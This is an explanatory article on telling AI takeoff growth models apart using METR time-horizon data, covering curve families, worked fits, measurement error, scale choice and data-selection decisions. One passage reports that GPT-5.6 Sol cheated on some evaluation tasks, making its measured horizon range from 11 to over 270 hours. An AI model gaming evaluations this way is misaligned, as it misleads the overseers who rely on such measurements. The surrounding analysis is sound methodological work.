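# Telling AI takeoff models apart with historical data: how to compare, test and weight growth forecasts

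## How several growth curves can fit the same record of AI progress

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability at research to ability far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about its speed and shape. Some expect progress to level off, some expect it to continue at a steady exponential pace, and others think it will keep accelerating once AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. All of them appeal to past measurements of AI progress, mostly the same ones. The same measurements can support different forecasts because curves that later diverge widely can be close together over the few years for which data exist.

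In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks that four of its researchers spent inside the AI company. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because the models themselves were helping. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR says that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". A sceptic quoted in the same article thought the report left out too much to support such fears. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so everyone else has to work mainly from the public record. METR adds that much of this redacted evidence had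 several plausible interpretations even for the people who saw it.

### What the record measures

The best-known part of that record is METR's series of time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes with a given probability, which is 50% unless stated otherwise. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. It put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Anthropic's newest model, at around 50 minutes, and found that the horizon of the best available models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR times skilled people on its tasks or estimates their times. It then fits a curve that relates each system's success rate to task length, as its March 2026 technical note describes.

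A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can do by how long they take people. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the system works alone for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

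The other common measure is a capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score per AI model. The research group Epoch publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five ECI points have corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. An index that rises by the same number of points every year therefore corresponds to a time horizon that doubles at regular intervals.

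Charts of horizons almost always use a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling takes up the same height, whether from 3.5 minutes to 7 or from 160 minutes to 320. If the doubling time stays constant, growth is exponential and the points lie on a straight line. If it keeps shrinking, growth is superexponential and the line bends upwards; if it lengthens, the line bends downwards. Arguments about the shape of takeoff that rely on this chart are mostly about whether the points follow a straight line or a curve.

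The published doubling times are consistent with more than one growth curve. In January 2026 METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with an enlarged set of tasks, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. (The longest series uses older estimates for three early models.) The falling figures could reflect steady acceleration or a single change of pace around 2024. The underlying pace may also have stayed closer to constant than the figures suggest, since a line fitted to only two years of noisy points can easily come out too steep. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days.

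### Trend curves and mechanism models

A trend curve, such as METR's seven-month doubling, is a formula fitted to capability over time, with no claim about causes. A mechanism model derives progress from inputs such as researchers, AI labour and compute (the computing power used to build and run AI).

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) retells a 1985 toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff that illustrates the second kind. In the model, human engineers double the speed of computers every two years until programs running on those computers take over their work. The programs' first doubling also takes two years, but they then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, at which point computing speed would be infinite. The shape of the growth follows from an assumption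 about who does the research, with no curve fitted to data. Anyone who doubts the result can challenge the assumption that faster thinking is all it takes to design and manufacture a faster chip.

The same trend curve can fit past scores whatever caused the growth, but a forecast depends on the cause. Naam reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's internal index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR's best guess, reported in Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026 came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam mentions, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up, and they leave open how much came from AI. If money is the main cause, scores should keep rising at the faster rate for as long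 as budgets keep growing at their new rate. If AI labour is the main cause, better models speed up the development of even better ones, and the growth in scores may accelerate again.

### Six families of curve

Six families cover most trend curves people have proposed for AI progress. In the formulas below, h is the time horizon, t is time in years, h₀ is the horizon at t = 0, and ln is the natural logarithm. The growth rate at a given moment is the slope of ln h, or the proportional increase per year. Dividing 0.693 by the growth rate gives the doubling time at that moment.

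| Family | Formula | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | h = h₀ · e^(kt) | k | constant |
| Quadratic in the logarithm | ln h = ln h₀ + bt + ct² | b + 2ct | shrinks if c > 0, but never to zero |
| Power law | h = a · t^n | n/t | lengthens in proportion to t |
| Hyperbolic | h = h₀ · (1 − t/T)^(−p) | p/(T − t) | shrinks to zero at t = T |
| Saturating (logistic) | h = K / (1 + (K/h₀ − 1) · e^(−kt)) | k(1 − h/K) | lengthens without limit as h nears K |
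| Two straight lines, break at t = s | ln h = ln h₀ + bt before s; ln h₀ + bs + J + m(t − s) after | b, then m | constant, then a different constant |

A quantity grows exponentially when its growth is proportional to its size. For AI, a plausible cause is that companies raise their spending on research and compute by a fixed percentage each year, and each rise produces the same percentage gain in capability.

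The quadratic lets the growth rate change steadily over time. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that, so that it roughly follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months. AI tools might have this effect if they took over another fixed share of research work each month and each share added the same amount to the growth rate. This growth is superexponential and can become extremely fast, but it never becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord uses the example to correct the common inference that a process must be hyperbolic if its growth rate is rising.

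An ordinary power law describes growth that never stops but slows in percentage terms. It arises when doubling capability less than doubles the speed of further progress. If speed rises with the square root of capability, for example, capability grows as the square of time. The usual explanation would be that good ideas become harder to find while the research effort stays the same size. Some analysts of METR's time-horizon data also use "power law" for the curve ln h = a + b · t^c, where h is the time horizon and t is time. This curve is exponential when c = 1 and superexponential when c is above 1, and its percentage growth slows when c is below 1. Readers need to check which curve a writer means, because the ordinary power law bends down on a logarithmic chart and the other can bend up.

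Solomonoff's toy model produces hyperbolic growth, and the standard cause of such growth is AI systems improving AI systems. The speed of progress is proportional to h^r with r greater than 1, and the exponent p in the table equals 1/(r − 1). The infinity at date T is less absurd than it sounds, at least for a time horizon. Ord points out that an infinite METR horizon would only mean that a system does the sort of task in METR's collection with perfect reliability at any length. Such a system could still lack abilities that those tasks do not test. For capability in general, he suspects that nobody in the field expects a literal infinity. The formula would stop applying some time before T, and its users claim only that it describes much of the growth before then. Ord's main objection concerns timing. Going from one AI system to its better successor takes time, and growth can reach infinity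 by a fixed date only if that time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. This is hard to believe, given how long it takes to train models and build chip factories.

Saturating growth begins like an exponential and flattens towards a ceiling K. Developers might run out of useful training data, or reach the limits of their type of hardware or algorithm. The flattening is hard to detect early because it starts gently. When the horizon is at a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate is only a tenth below its starting value. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its data, because when only the early part of the curve is available, small differences in the measurements lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. METR adds that it has seen no sign of slowing, which is reasonable evidence against a nearby ceiling but little evidence against a much higher one.

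The last family consists of two exponentials joined at a break. A one-off change in how companies build AI could produce it, and the obvious candidate is the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's first was o1. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* draws the record this way, with horizons growing about 3.3-fold a year on METR's original estimate and about tenfold a year in the models from 2024 on. Its chart also includes a possible second break, with a return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. A break can change the level as well as the slope, and the J in the formula allows for such a jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's index scores with several different trend lines. One version has a jump at the arrival of Mythos, a family of Anthropic models larger than its earlier ones, followed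 by a slope 1.63 times the old one. dprkay reports that this matches the points quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone in its assessment, so both readings include a steeper slope, but they differ on how much steeper it is, which determines the forecast.

Different families of curves could describe AI progress at different times. Ord describes a scenario in which capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human researchers, then superexponentially as AI shortens each round of development, then exponentially again at machine speed, and finally levels off. In that scenario, an exponential curve fitted to data from the first phase would describe that phase correctly but mispredict the next.

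### Three curves through six models

A calculation with six models from METR's January 2026 table shows how far the measurements narrow the choice of growth curve. The models are GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic, released between 14 March 2023 and 24 November 2025. Their scores are not quite a frontier series, in which each model sets a new record on release, because Claude Opus 4 scored below o3. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, so its later figures differ somewhat from these.

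An exponential, a hyperbolic and a logistic curve can each pass exactly through GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes. If t is the number of years since GPT-4's release, Opus 4.5 falls at t = 2.70. Its horizon is 91.4 times GPT-4's, or 6.51 doublings.

- For the exponential, 6.51 doublings in 2.70 years make 2.41 doublings a year, or one every 151 days.
- For the hyperbola, set the date of infinity at t = 5, which is 14 March 2028. The curve is then 3.5 · (1 − t/5)^(−p), and it reaches 320 minutes at t = 2.70 if p is about 5.82.
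- For the logistic, set the ceiling at 2,000 minutes, a little over 33 hours. The curve is then 2,000 / (1 + 570.4 · e^(−1.737t)).

The table sets the three curves against METR's estimates and their 95% intervals, all in minutes.

| AI model and release date | METR's estimate (95% interval) | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
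| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | 60 (32–106) | 92 | 62 | 99 |
| o3, 16 April 2025 | 121 (74–201) | 116 | 82 | 124 |
| Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 101 (58–170) | 137 | 100 | 146 |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 214 (117–480) | 194 | 157 | 204 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 320 (170–729) | 320 | 320 | 320 |

Every value lies inside its interval, so the table gives no reason to reject any of the three curves. The hyperbola comes very close to the estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 but falls well short for o3 and GPT-5, while the other two curves show roughly the opposite pattern.

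On 24 November 2028, three years after the last data point, the exponential gives a horizon of about 800 hours, or about five months of full-time human work. The logistic gives about 32 hours, or four working days. The hyperbola has no value on that date because it reaches infinity in March 2028. The curves already grow at different rates at the end of the data, in November 2025, when the doubling time is 100 days on the hyperbola, 151 on the exponential and 174 on the logistic. But METR measures the horizon itself, and all three curves give the same horizon on that day.

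The next record-setting models do not immediately help distinguish the curves. For early February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the logistic gives 7.1 hours, the exponential 7.5 and the hyperbola 9.0. METR's estimate was 12 hours, above all three, and many people read it as a sign of acceleration. But its interval, as Lee notes, ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving little to establish an upper limit. All three values fall within that interval, so the estimate again rules out none of the curves.

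The exercise shows that the curves are compatible with the published intervals, which is weaker than a statistical fit. In a fit, every point would influence the curve, whereas here two points determine it and the other four can only rule it out. A fit would also account for the models' errors probably being correlated, since METR ran the models on largely the same tasks. The date of infinity and the ceiling were free choices, and other values work too. A hyperbola through the same two end points stays inside all the intervals if it reaches infinity at any date from about mid-July 2027 onwards, and a logistic does so with any ceiling above about 19 hours. The hyperbola approaches the exponential as that date moves later, and the logistic does as the ceiling rises.

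The hyperbola's exponent p of 5.82 corresponds to r = 1.17, which means that a doubling of the horizon raises the speed of progress 2.25-fold, compared with exactly twofold on the exponential. Because of this difference of about an eighth, the exponential gives a horizon of five months of work in late 2028, while the hyperbola reaches infinity in the spring of that year. No measurement of AI capability is nearly precise enough to detect a difference that small.

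A more careful analysis by Moss, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, gives a similar result. Moss fitted four shapes to the task-by-task results behind the horizons, using a Bayesian model, which starts from stated prior beliefs and updates them with the data. The shapes were a straight line in the logarithm of the horizon, a quadratic, a power law with the power inside the logarithm, and a curve with a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well. On average, the straight line forecast that the horizon would pass one month in September 2028, the power law in January 2028 and the quadratic in November 2027. For a horizon of 125 years, which Moss discusses in connection with forecasts of fully automated programming, the dates were further apart, at July 2032, June 2030 and December 2029 respectively. The curve with a ceiling almost never reached either level.

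Moss also tried a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the prior, so the forecast came almost entirely from the assumption. This agrees with the wide range of dates that pass in the six-model example. Moss warns that the ranges around all these forecasts are too narrow, because the analysis treats the human task times as exact when many are rough.

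### Underdetermination in principle and in practice

Philosophers of science call the idea that evidence can never single out one theory underdetermination. Nelson Goodman illustrated it in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds that miners dig up after the date. Growth curves have the same problem, since "The horizon doubles every 151 days until 24 November 2025 and then never changes again" fits the six models exactly as well as the plain exponential does. Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a physicist never tests a hypothesis alone, only together with the assumptions that connect it to the instruments, and W. V. Quine extended the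 argument in 1951 to everything a person believes. If the next AI model scores far below the exponential, a defender of the exponential can blame the tasks, the human timings, or the way METR prompted the model. Ord makes a related mathematical argument that whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date depends on its behaviour over the whole range of capability, so measurements over a limited stretch can neither confirm nor exclude it unless the forecaster assumes a type of formula beforehand. More data will not solve these problems. People deal with them by preferring simple formulas and formulas with a believable cause, and those preferences do not come from the data.

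The claim that present measurements fail to separate a handful of named formulas is different and much weaker, and it may well stop being true. The measurements have already ruled out some curves. METR reports that for models from early 2019 to March 2025 an exponential fits far better than growth by a fixed number of minutes a year, and far better than the hyperbola it tried. This does not contradict the six-model example, which starts only in 2023 and leaves the exponent free to vary. How much the older record can exclude is still disputed. A commenter on Moss's analysis guessed that the straight line and a power law with only a slight upward bend would best fit the whole record back to 2019. Moss then added the early data and found the four shapes still close, though the early models put a kink in the record that no single smooth curve follows well. The other obstacles are the short series,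 the wide intervals and, above all, the difficulty of measuring the newest models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is becoming more difficult. For 24 November 2026, the three curves of the example give 17 hours for the logistic, 28 for the exponential and 147 for the hyperbola. The highest is more than eight times the lowest, a gap large enough to detect even with a fair amount of noise. But METR warned in May 2026 that its collection of tasks gives unreliable readings above 16 hours.

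## Preparing the data: what is measured, on what scale, with what error

The 16-hour limit comes from how METR calculates a time horizon from human timings, test runs of AI models and a fitted curve. Each stage introduces errors, some of which can distort the resulting trend.

### From human timings to a doubling time

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), describes METR's procedure and reanalyses its public data. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 collection has 228 software tasks in 79 families of related tasks. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the answer. Software engineers typically make about four timed attempts at a task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which averages their logarithms and so limits the influence of one very slow person. METR had no usable timings for 29%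 of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate of the time.

If engineers' times on a task typically differ from the average by a factor of two, the geometric mean of four attempts will typically be off by a factor of 1.4. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR took its timings from a very small and biased sample of its own peers. Such a sample affects the level of the trend more than its shape. If every recorded time were 30% too long, every horizon would be 30% too long and the doubling time would stay the same.

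An error that grows with task length does more harm. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that METR has far fewer very long tasks than short ones and more often has to guess how long they take humans. Cost is part of the reason. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and he doubts that experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to do it.

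METR then runs each AI model several times on each task, but these runs are not independent. If they were, all of a model's runs on a task would have the same outcome in about 60% of model-task pairs. Nguyen and Fithian count 83%. A model that fails a task once usually fails it again, so treating ten runs as ten separate observations makes the error margins too narrow.

The next stage is the curve. For each AI model METR fits

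ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, and α and β are numbers estimated for that model. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. With α = 3.6 and β = 0.6, for example, the model succeeds on 92% of four-minute tasks and on 9% of 16-hour tasks, and its horizon is 64 minutes. Its horizon at 80% success is only 13 minutes. That second figure depends more heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, and Moss's reanalysis puts METR's 80% horizons off by an order of magnitude.

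The curve uses tasks of every length, so a few results far from the 50% point can move the horizon. shash42's *How to game the METR plot* (2025) gives an example from METR's original collection. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, yet METR put its horizon at 59 minutes because the model solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which pulled the curve down. There were only six of these tasks, and most were cybersecurity contests. shash42 suspects Anthropic had been careful about training cybersecurity skills. The collection had 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range where the frontier moved during 2025.

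The problem is worse at the top of the range. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which he remembered as 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours.

METR uses the release dates only in the last stage, when it regresses the logarithm of the horizon on the date to get the doubling time. Nothing in the earlier stages forces the horizons to grow over time, let alone exponentially, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that they have done so.

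METR has also had to revise its figures, and its March 2026 correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at 131 days per doubling. If the full cut applied to Claude Opus 4.5 and none of it to GPT-4, the doubling time of the exponential through those two models would rise from 151 to 159 days. Because the correction lowered the horizons of recent models, it also slightly reduced the apparent acceleration.

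How cheating is scored has a much larger effect. METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores the runs in which the model cheated. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or about 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. There is no neutral way to score these runs. A success by cheating shows that the model can find a loophole, which is a different skill from doing the task. But counting the run as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly.

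### The unit decides the shape

An increasing transformation of a score keeps the AI models in the same order but can change the shape of the curve through them. Earthquakes are an example, since seismologists can correctly describe them by magnitude or by the energy they release. Each step of magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so a series that rises by one magnitude a year is a straight line when plotted as magnitude and an exponential when plotted as energy.

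The time horizon doubles with roughly every five-point rise in the ECI, so it is roughly proportional to 2^(C/5), where C is the ECI score. A steady rise in the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, and the statement "AI progress is exponential" is incomplete without the unit of measurement.

Progress looks slow on a third scale, the average success rate. A commenter on shash42's post gives average success rates on METR's tasks of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. That is a gain of nine percentage points over several months of heavy investment, during which the horizon roughly tripled. An infinite horizon corresponds to a success rate of 100%, so whether a measure goes to infinity also depends on the scale.

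None of these scales is clearly the true one. Test results show which model did better, but not how much more capable it is. To estimate distances between models, Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The assumed curve determines how many index points separate a score of 50% from one of 90%, and other S-shaped curves could fit about as well. The horizon has the same problem. If ability were proportional to hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 at 5.3 hours to Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours would be larger than all earlier progress put together, which few people believe. Taking logarithms avoids this, but it treats the step from 30 seconds to a minute as equal to the step from 8 hours to 16, and nothing in the data shows that they are equal.

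The best defence of the horizon is that people know what an hour of work is. Nguyen and Fithian, comparing the two measures, note that Epoch can combine many benchmarks because it does not tie its index to anything outside them, but that this makes the index harder to interpret. Even shash42, who thinks people read far too much into METR's chart, considers task length more informative about automation and its economic effects than accuracy is. A forecast of month-long tasks by 2028 is also a definite claim about the world, unlike a forecast of an index score.

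This is a good reason to state forecasts in hours, but not to expect the logarithm of hours to keep rising in a straight line. The hours also measure a particular kind of work. Witkin stresses that METR's tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people or AI agents, and rarely penalize mistakes. Human time predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding of a low correlation for video understanding, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

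Another concern is that METR's method produces the exponential by itself. shash42 argued that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a model that solves a few more tasks will almost automatically continue the trend. A METR staff member, speaking personally, replied that the trend stays exponential if a straight line replaces the logistic curve. The staff member said it is exponential because METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of their length and models' average scores rise at a fairly steady rate. Another commenter used only the tasks near each candidate horizon and got wider intervals but a similar trend. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a set of mathematical programming problems, also found that two different curves ranked the models alike and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The choice of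 curve therefore matters a good deal for one model's horizon but little for the overall trend, while the choice of unit matters for both.

Some findings do not depend on the choice of scale. The date when ability passes a given level is the same on every increasing scale, and so is the date of a sharp break in the trend. If the level does not jump at the break, the ratio between the slopes just after and just before it also stays the same, because a smooth change of scale multiplies both slopes by the same number at that point. But a suitable change of scale can straighten or reverse a gradual bend.

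### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the straight line in log₂ t with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, which they constrained never to fall and shared across all 26 AIs. In a second version, they also gave each task its own difficulty and allowed the results of related tasks, and of repeated runs, to be correlated.

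For the AIs, the difficulty of the tasks in METR's collection rose almost in a straight line over most of the range of task lengths, but hardly at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

To check whether the extra flexibility improved predictions, they fitted each version to about four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. Both versions with a spline beat the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual AIs the difference was within the noise, so the evidence for using a spline comes from the pooled result.

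A made-up example shows how a flat stretch can distort a trend. Suppose difficulty rises by one unit with every doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises by only a quarter of a unit per doubling. An AI developer's models start with a horizon of 30 seconds and gain two units of ability every year. Their horizon is 2 minutes after one year, 61 minutes after two, about 4 hours after three and about 16 hours after four. It grows fourfold every year except the second, when it grows about thirtyfold, even though ability rises at a constant rate. An analyst with only the first two years of data would report a sharp acceleration, while one whose data began after the first year would report a sharp slowdown.

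This affects METR's published series less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each AI's estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities almost coincide with the logarithms of METR's horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 is perfect agreement). The new spline-based horizons match METR's visibly less well. METR assumes a straight line, which ignores the flat stretch, so its chart is close to a chart of ability with the axis labelled in minutes. A bend in the published chart is therefore hard to attribute to the flat stretch. The same assumption means that readers cannot take the minutes literally between 2 and 30, which weakens the claim that the unit is easy to interpret.

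Converting ability into human time with the spline changes the early points. Some of the new estimates for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, lie outside METR's 95% intervals, while those for the strongest AIs hardly change. In a short series, early points strongly affect the estimated doubling time. Using METR's estimate of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4's horizon, the doubling time between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 is 151 days. It would be 179 days if GPT-4's horizon were twice as long and 131 days if it were half as long.

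Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship may change again beyond the longest current tasks, which take people about 30 hours. If ability rose steadily, another flat stretch there would make the horizon rise sharply, resembling early hyperbolic growth, while a steep stretch would make the horizon appear to plateau.

### Errors that the models have in common

Independent errors scatter the points around a trend, and adding more AI models averages them out. But METR grades the models on largely the same tasks, so they share part of the error, and adding models does not remove that part. If the shared error multiplied every horizon by the same factor, it would not change the trend's shape. However, a model's estimated horizon depends most on the tasks near its own level, so models released around the same time tend to share errors that much earlier or later models do not. These errors move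 their points off the trend together, which looks like a bend if it happens near the end of the series.

Suppose METR's human times are accurate up to one hour but increasingly too long beyond it, until a task recorded as 32 hours really takes 16. Models whose true horizon goes from 1 hour to 16 have made four doublings but appear to have made five. If the true doubling time is 150 days throughout, the measured doubling time will be 150 days up to one hour and average 120 days after it. Growth will appear to speed up by 25%, and this will be visible in every model released in the period. The error could also go the other way, because METR averages only successful attempts. On very hard tasks the people who succeed may be unusually quick, which would make long tasks look too short and flatten the trend.

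This could have happened with the 14 tasks of one to four hours in the original collection. Many of them concerned cybersecurity or machine-learning engineering, and METR had published descriptions of their subjects. shash42 notes that AI companies were training for these skills anyway, but does not accuse them of training for METR's chart. If that training made the 14 tasks easier for AI than other work of the same length, METR's estimates for all the leading models of 2025 would have been too high.

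For the same reason, agreement between different measures is weaker confirmation than it seems. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examines four measures, including the ECI, and finds a clear speed-up in several of them around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. It cautions that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a program can check the answer. Measures built from easily checked tasks can therefore all show an acceleration even if progress on other kinds of work has not sped up.

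One useful check is to refit the trend with whole families of tasks left out, a few at a time. If the bend disappears when two or three families are removed, it came from those tasks. This check can't detect an error that affects every task in the collection, which can be found only by using different tasks.

METR's capability update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers public models and includes such tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models did worse where the work required judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, for example, its staff found none of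 the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The longer tasks should help with the 16-hour limit. The judgment tasks address the possibility that the whole record describes only work that is easy to check. Poor results on them do not rule out fast improvement, because a single measurement gives no growth rate. Repeated measurements on real work are rarer, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October.

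Adding tasks can also introduce error. If an analyst takes older models' horizons from the old collection and newer models' from the new one, any difference between the collections will look like a break in the trend. The analyst can avoid this by running a good number of models on both. METR did so in January 2026 for 14 of the 33 models with older estimates, and the new horizons generally fell within the old intervals. It left out others because they were no longer available or had been far from the frontier, and running GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required major changes to the software through which models use tools. The extra tasks moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 only a little, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, but made it much more precise. The old interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the new one from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours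 9 minutes.

### Choices to record before fitting

Even with perfect measurements, an analyst has to choose which data points to fit. This choice can change the shape of the trend, so the analyst should write it down before seeing which curve fits best.

The usual choice is a frontier series, because takeoff forecasts concern the best systems. A series of all models would partly reflect how many small, cheap ones companies happened to release. But a frontier series is biased upward, because when two equally good models come out together, the one with the more favourable measurement error becomes the record. The published interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet implies a standard error of about 0.44 doublings. If two models have independent errors of that size, the better score will be about a quarter of a doubling too high on average. With the much wider interval of Claude Opus 4.6, the excess is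 about half a doubling. The real bias is smaller, because part of the error is common to both models and cancels out, but it grows as the measurements get noisier, which adds a slight upward bend to the trend. METR also skips some releases for lack of capacity, so its list of records may have gaps.

Dates raise a similar problem. METR uses public release dates, but a theory of how quickly companies improve their models concerns when they finish training them. Suppose a company finishes training two models 24 months apart and releases the first six months after training and the second three months after. The release dates are only 21 months apart, so progress appears 14% faster than it was. Training dates would remove this distortion, but outsiders seldom know them. Even inside a company, a model may have several versions. dprkay noticed that two unreleased models in METR's chart of Anthropic's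 index share dates with public ones, and took them to be different stages of the same underlying models. The scores in each pair differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

Unreleased models should be in the whole series or in none of it. If they appear only at the end, the last models are plotted at an earlier stage of their lives than the rest, which steepens the trend. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had put its acceleration at 1.7 times, and that METR got 1.9 partly by including unreleased models. dprkay redrew the same chart with public models only, with Anthropic's Opus models only, and with the largest family available at each date. Restricting the series to one family makes the models more comparable but leaves fewer points.

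The start date of a trend should be chosen for a reason independent of the data. METR's doubling time falls from 196 days to 89 as the start date moves from 2019 to 2024, so an analyst who picks 2024 because growth appears to speed up there has partly assumed the result. The arrival of reasoning models is a better reason because it is an event outside the data. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR compares recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae reports METR's caution that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace afterwards look like an acceleration.

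The written record should also name the version of the task collection, the success level, the unit and the rule for scoring cheating. Choosing between frontier and all models, release and training dates, public and internal models, and three start dates already gives 24 possible series. Publishing only the most strongly curved series would tell readers very little about AI, but fitting all 24 and publishing the spread gives them a fair idea of how much the result depends on these choices.

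## Checking whether the data could tell the models apart at all

Once an analyst has chosen a series, the next step is to work out how large a difference between growth curves it could reveal. Many analysts skip this step and start comparing fits. Before a trial, medical researchers calculate how many patients they need, because a trial with too few will usually find nothing whether or not the drug works. Similarly, finding no acceleration in METR's series is only weak evidence that there was none if the series is too short and noisy for acceleration to be detected.

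### The smallest bend that would show

The simplest case is a straight line against a quadratic. Let y be the logarithm of the time horizon to base 2, so that one unit is one doubling, and let t be time in years counted from the middle of the record. The quadratic is then

y = a + bt + ct²

and c measures the bend. The growth rate is b + 2ct doublings a year, so it rises by 2c every year. If c is zero, growth is exponential.

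Suppose the record has n AI models, evenly spaced over w years, and each horizon has an independent random error with a standard deviation of σ doublings. A straight line fitted to a curved series absorbs its average level and slope. What remains of t² is t² − w²/12, and the mean square of this remainder over the record is w⁴/180. The standard error of c, which is the typical error in estimating it, is therefore

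SE(c) = σ / √(n · w⁴/180) ≈ 13.4σ / (√n · w²)

METR (2026) puts the error bars on its time horizons at about a factor of two in each direction historically, and wider for recent models, in a note on the measure's limitations. A 95% interval of one doubling each way implies a σ of about 0.5 doublings. With 15 models over three years, roughly the size of METR's January 2026 re-estimate, the standard error is about 0.19.

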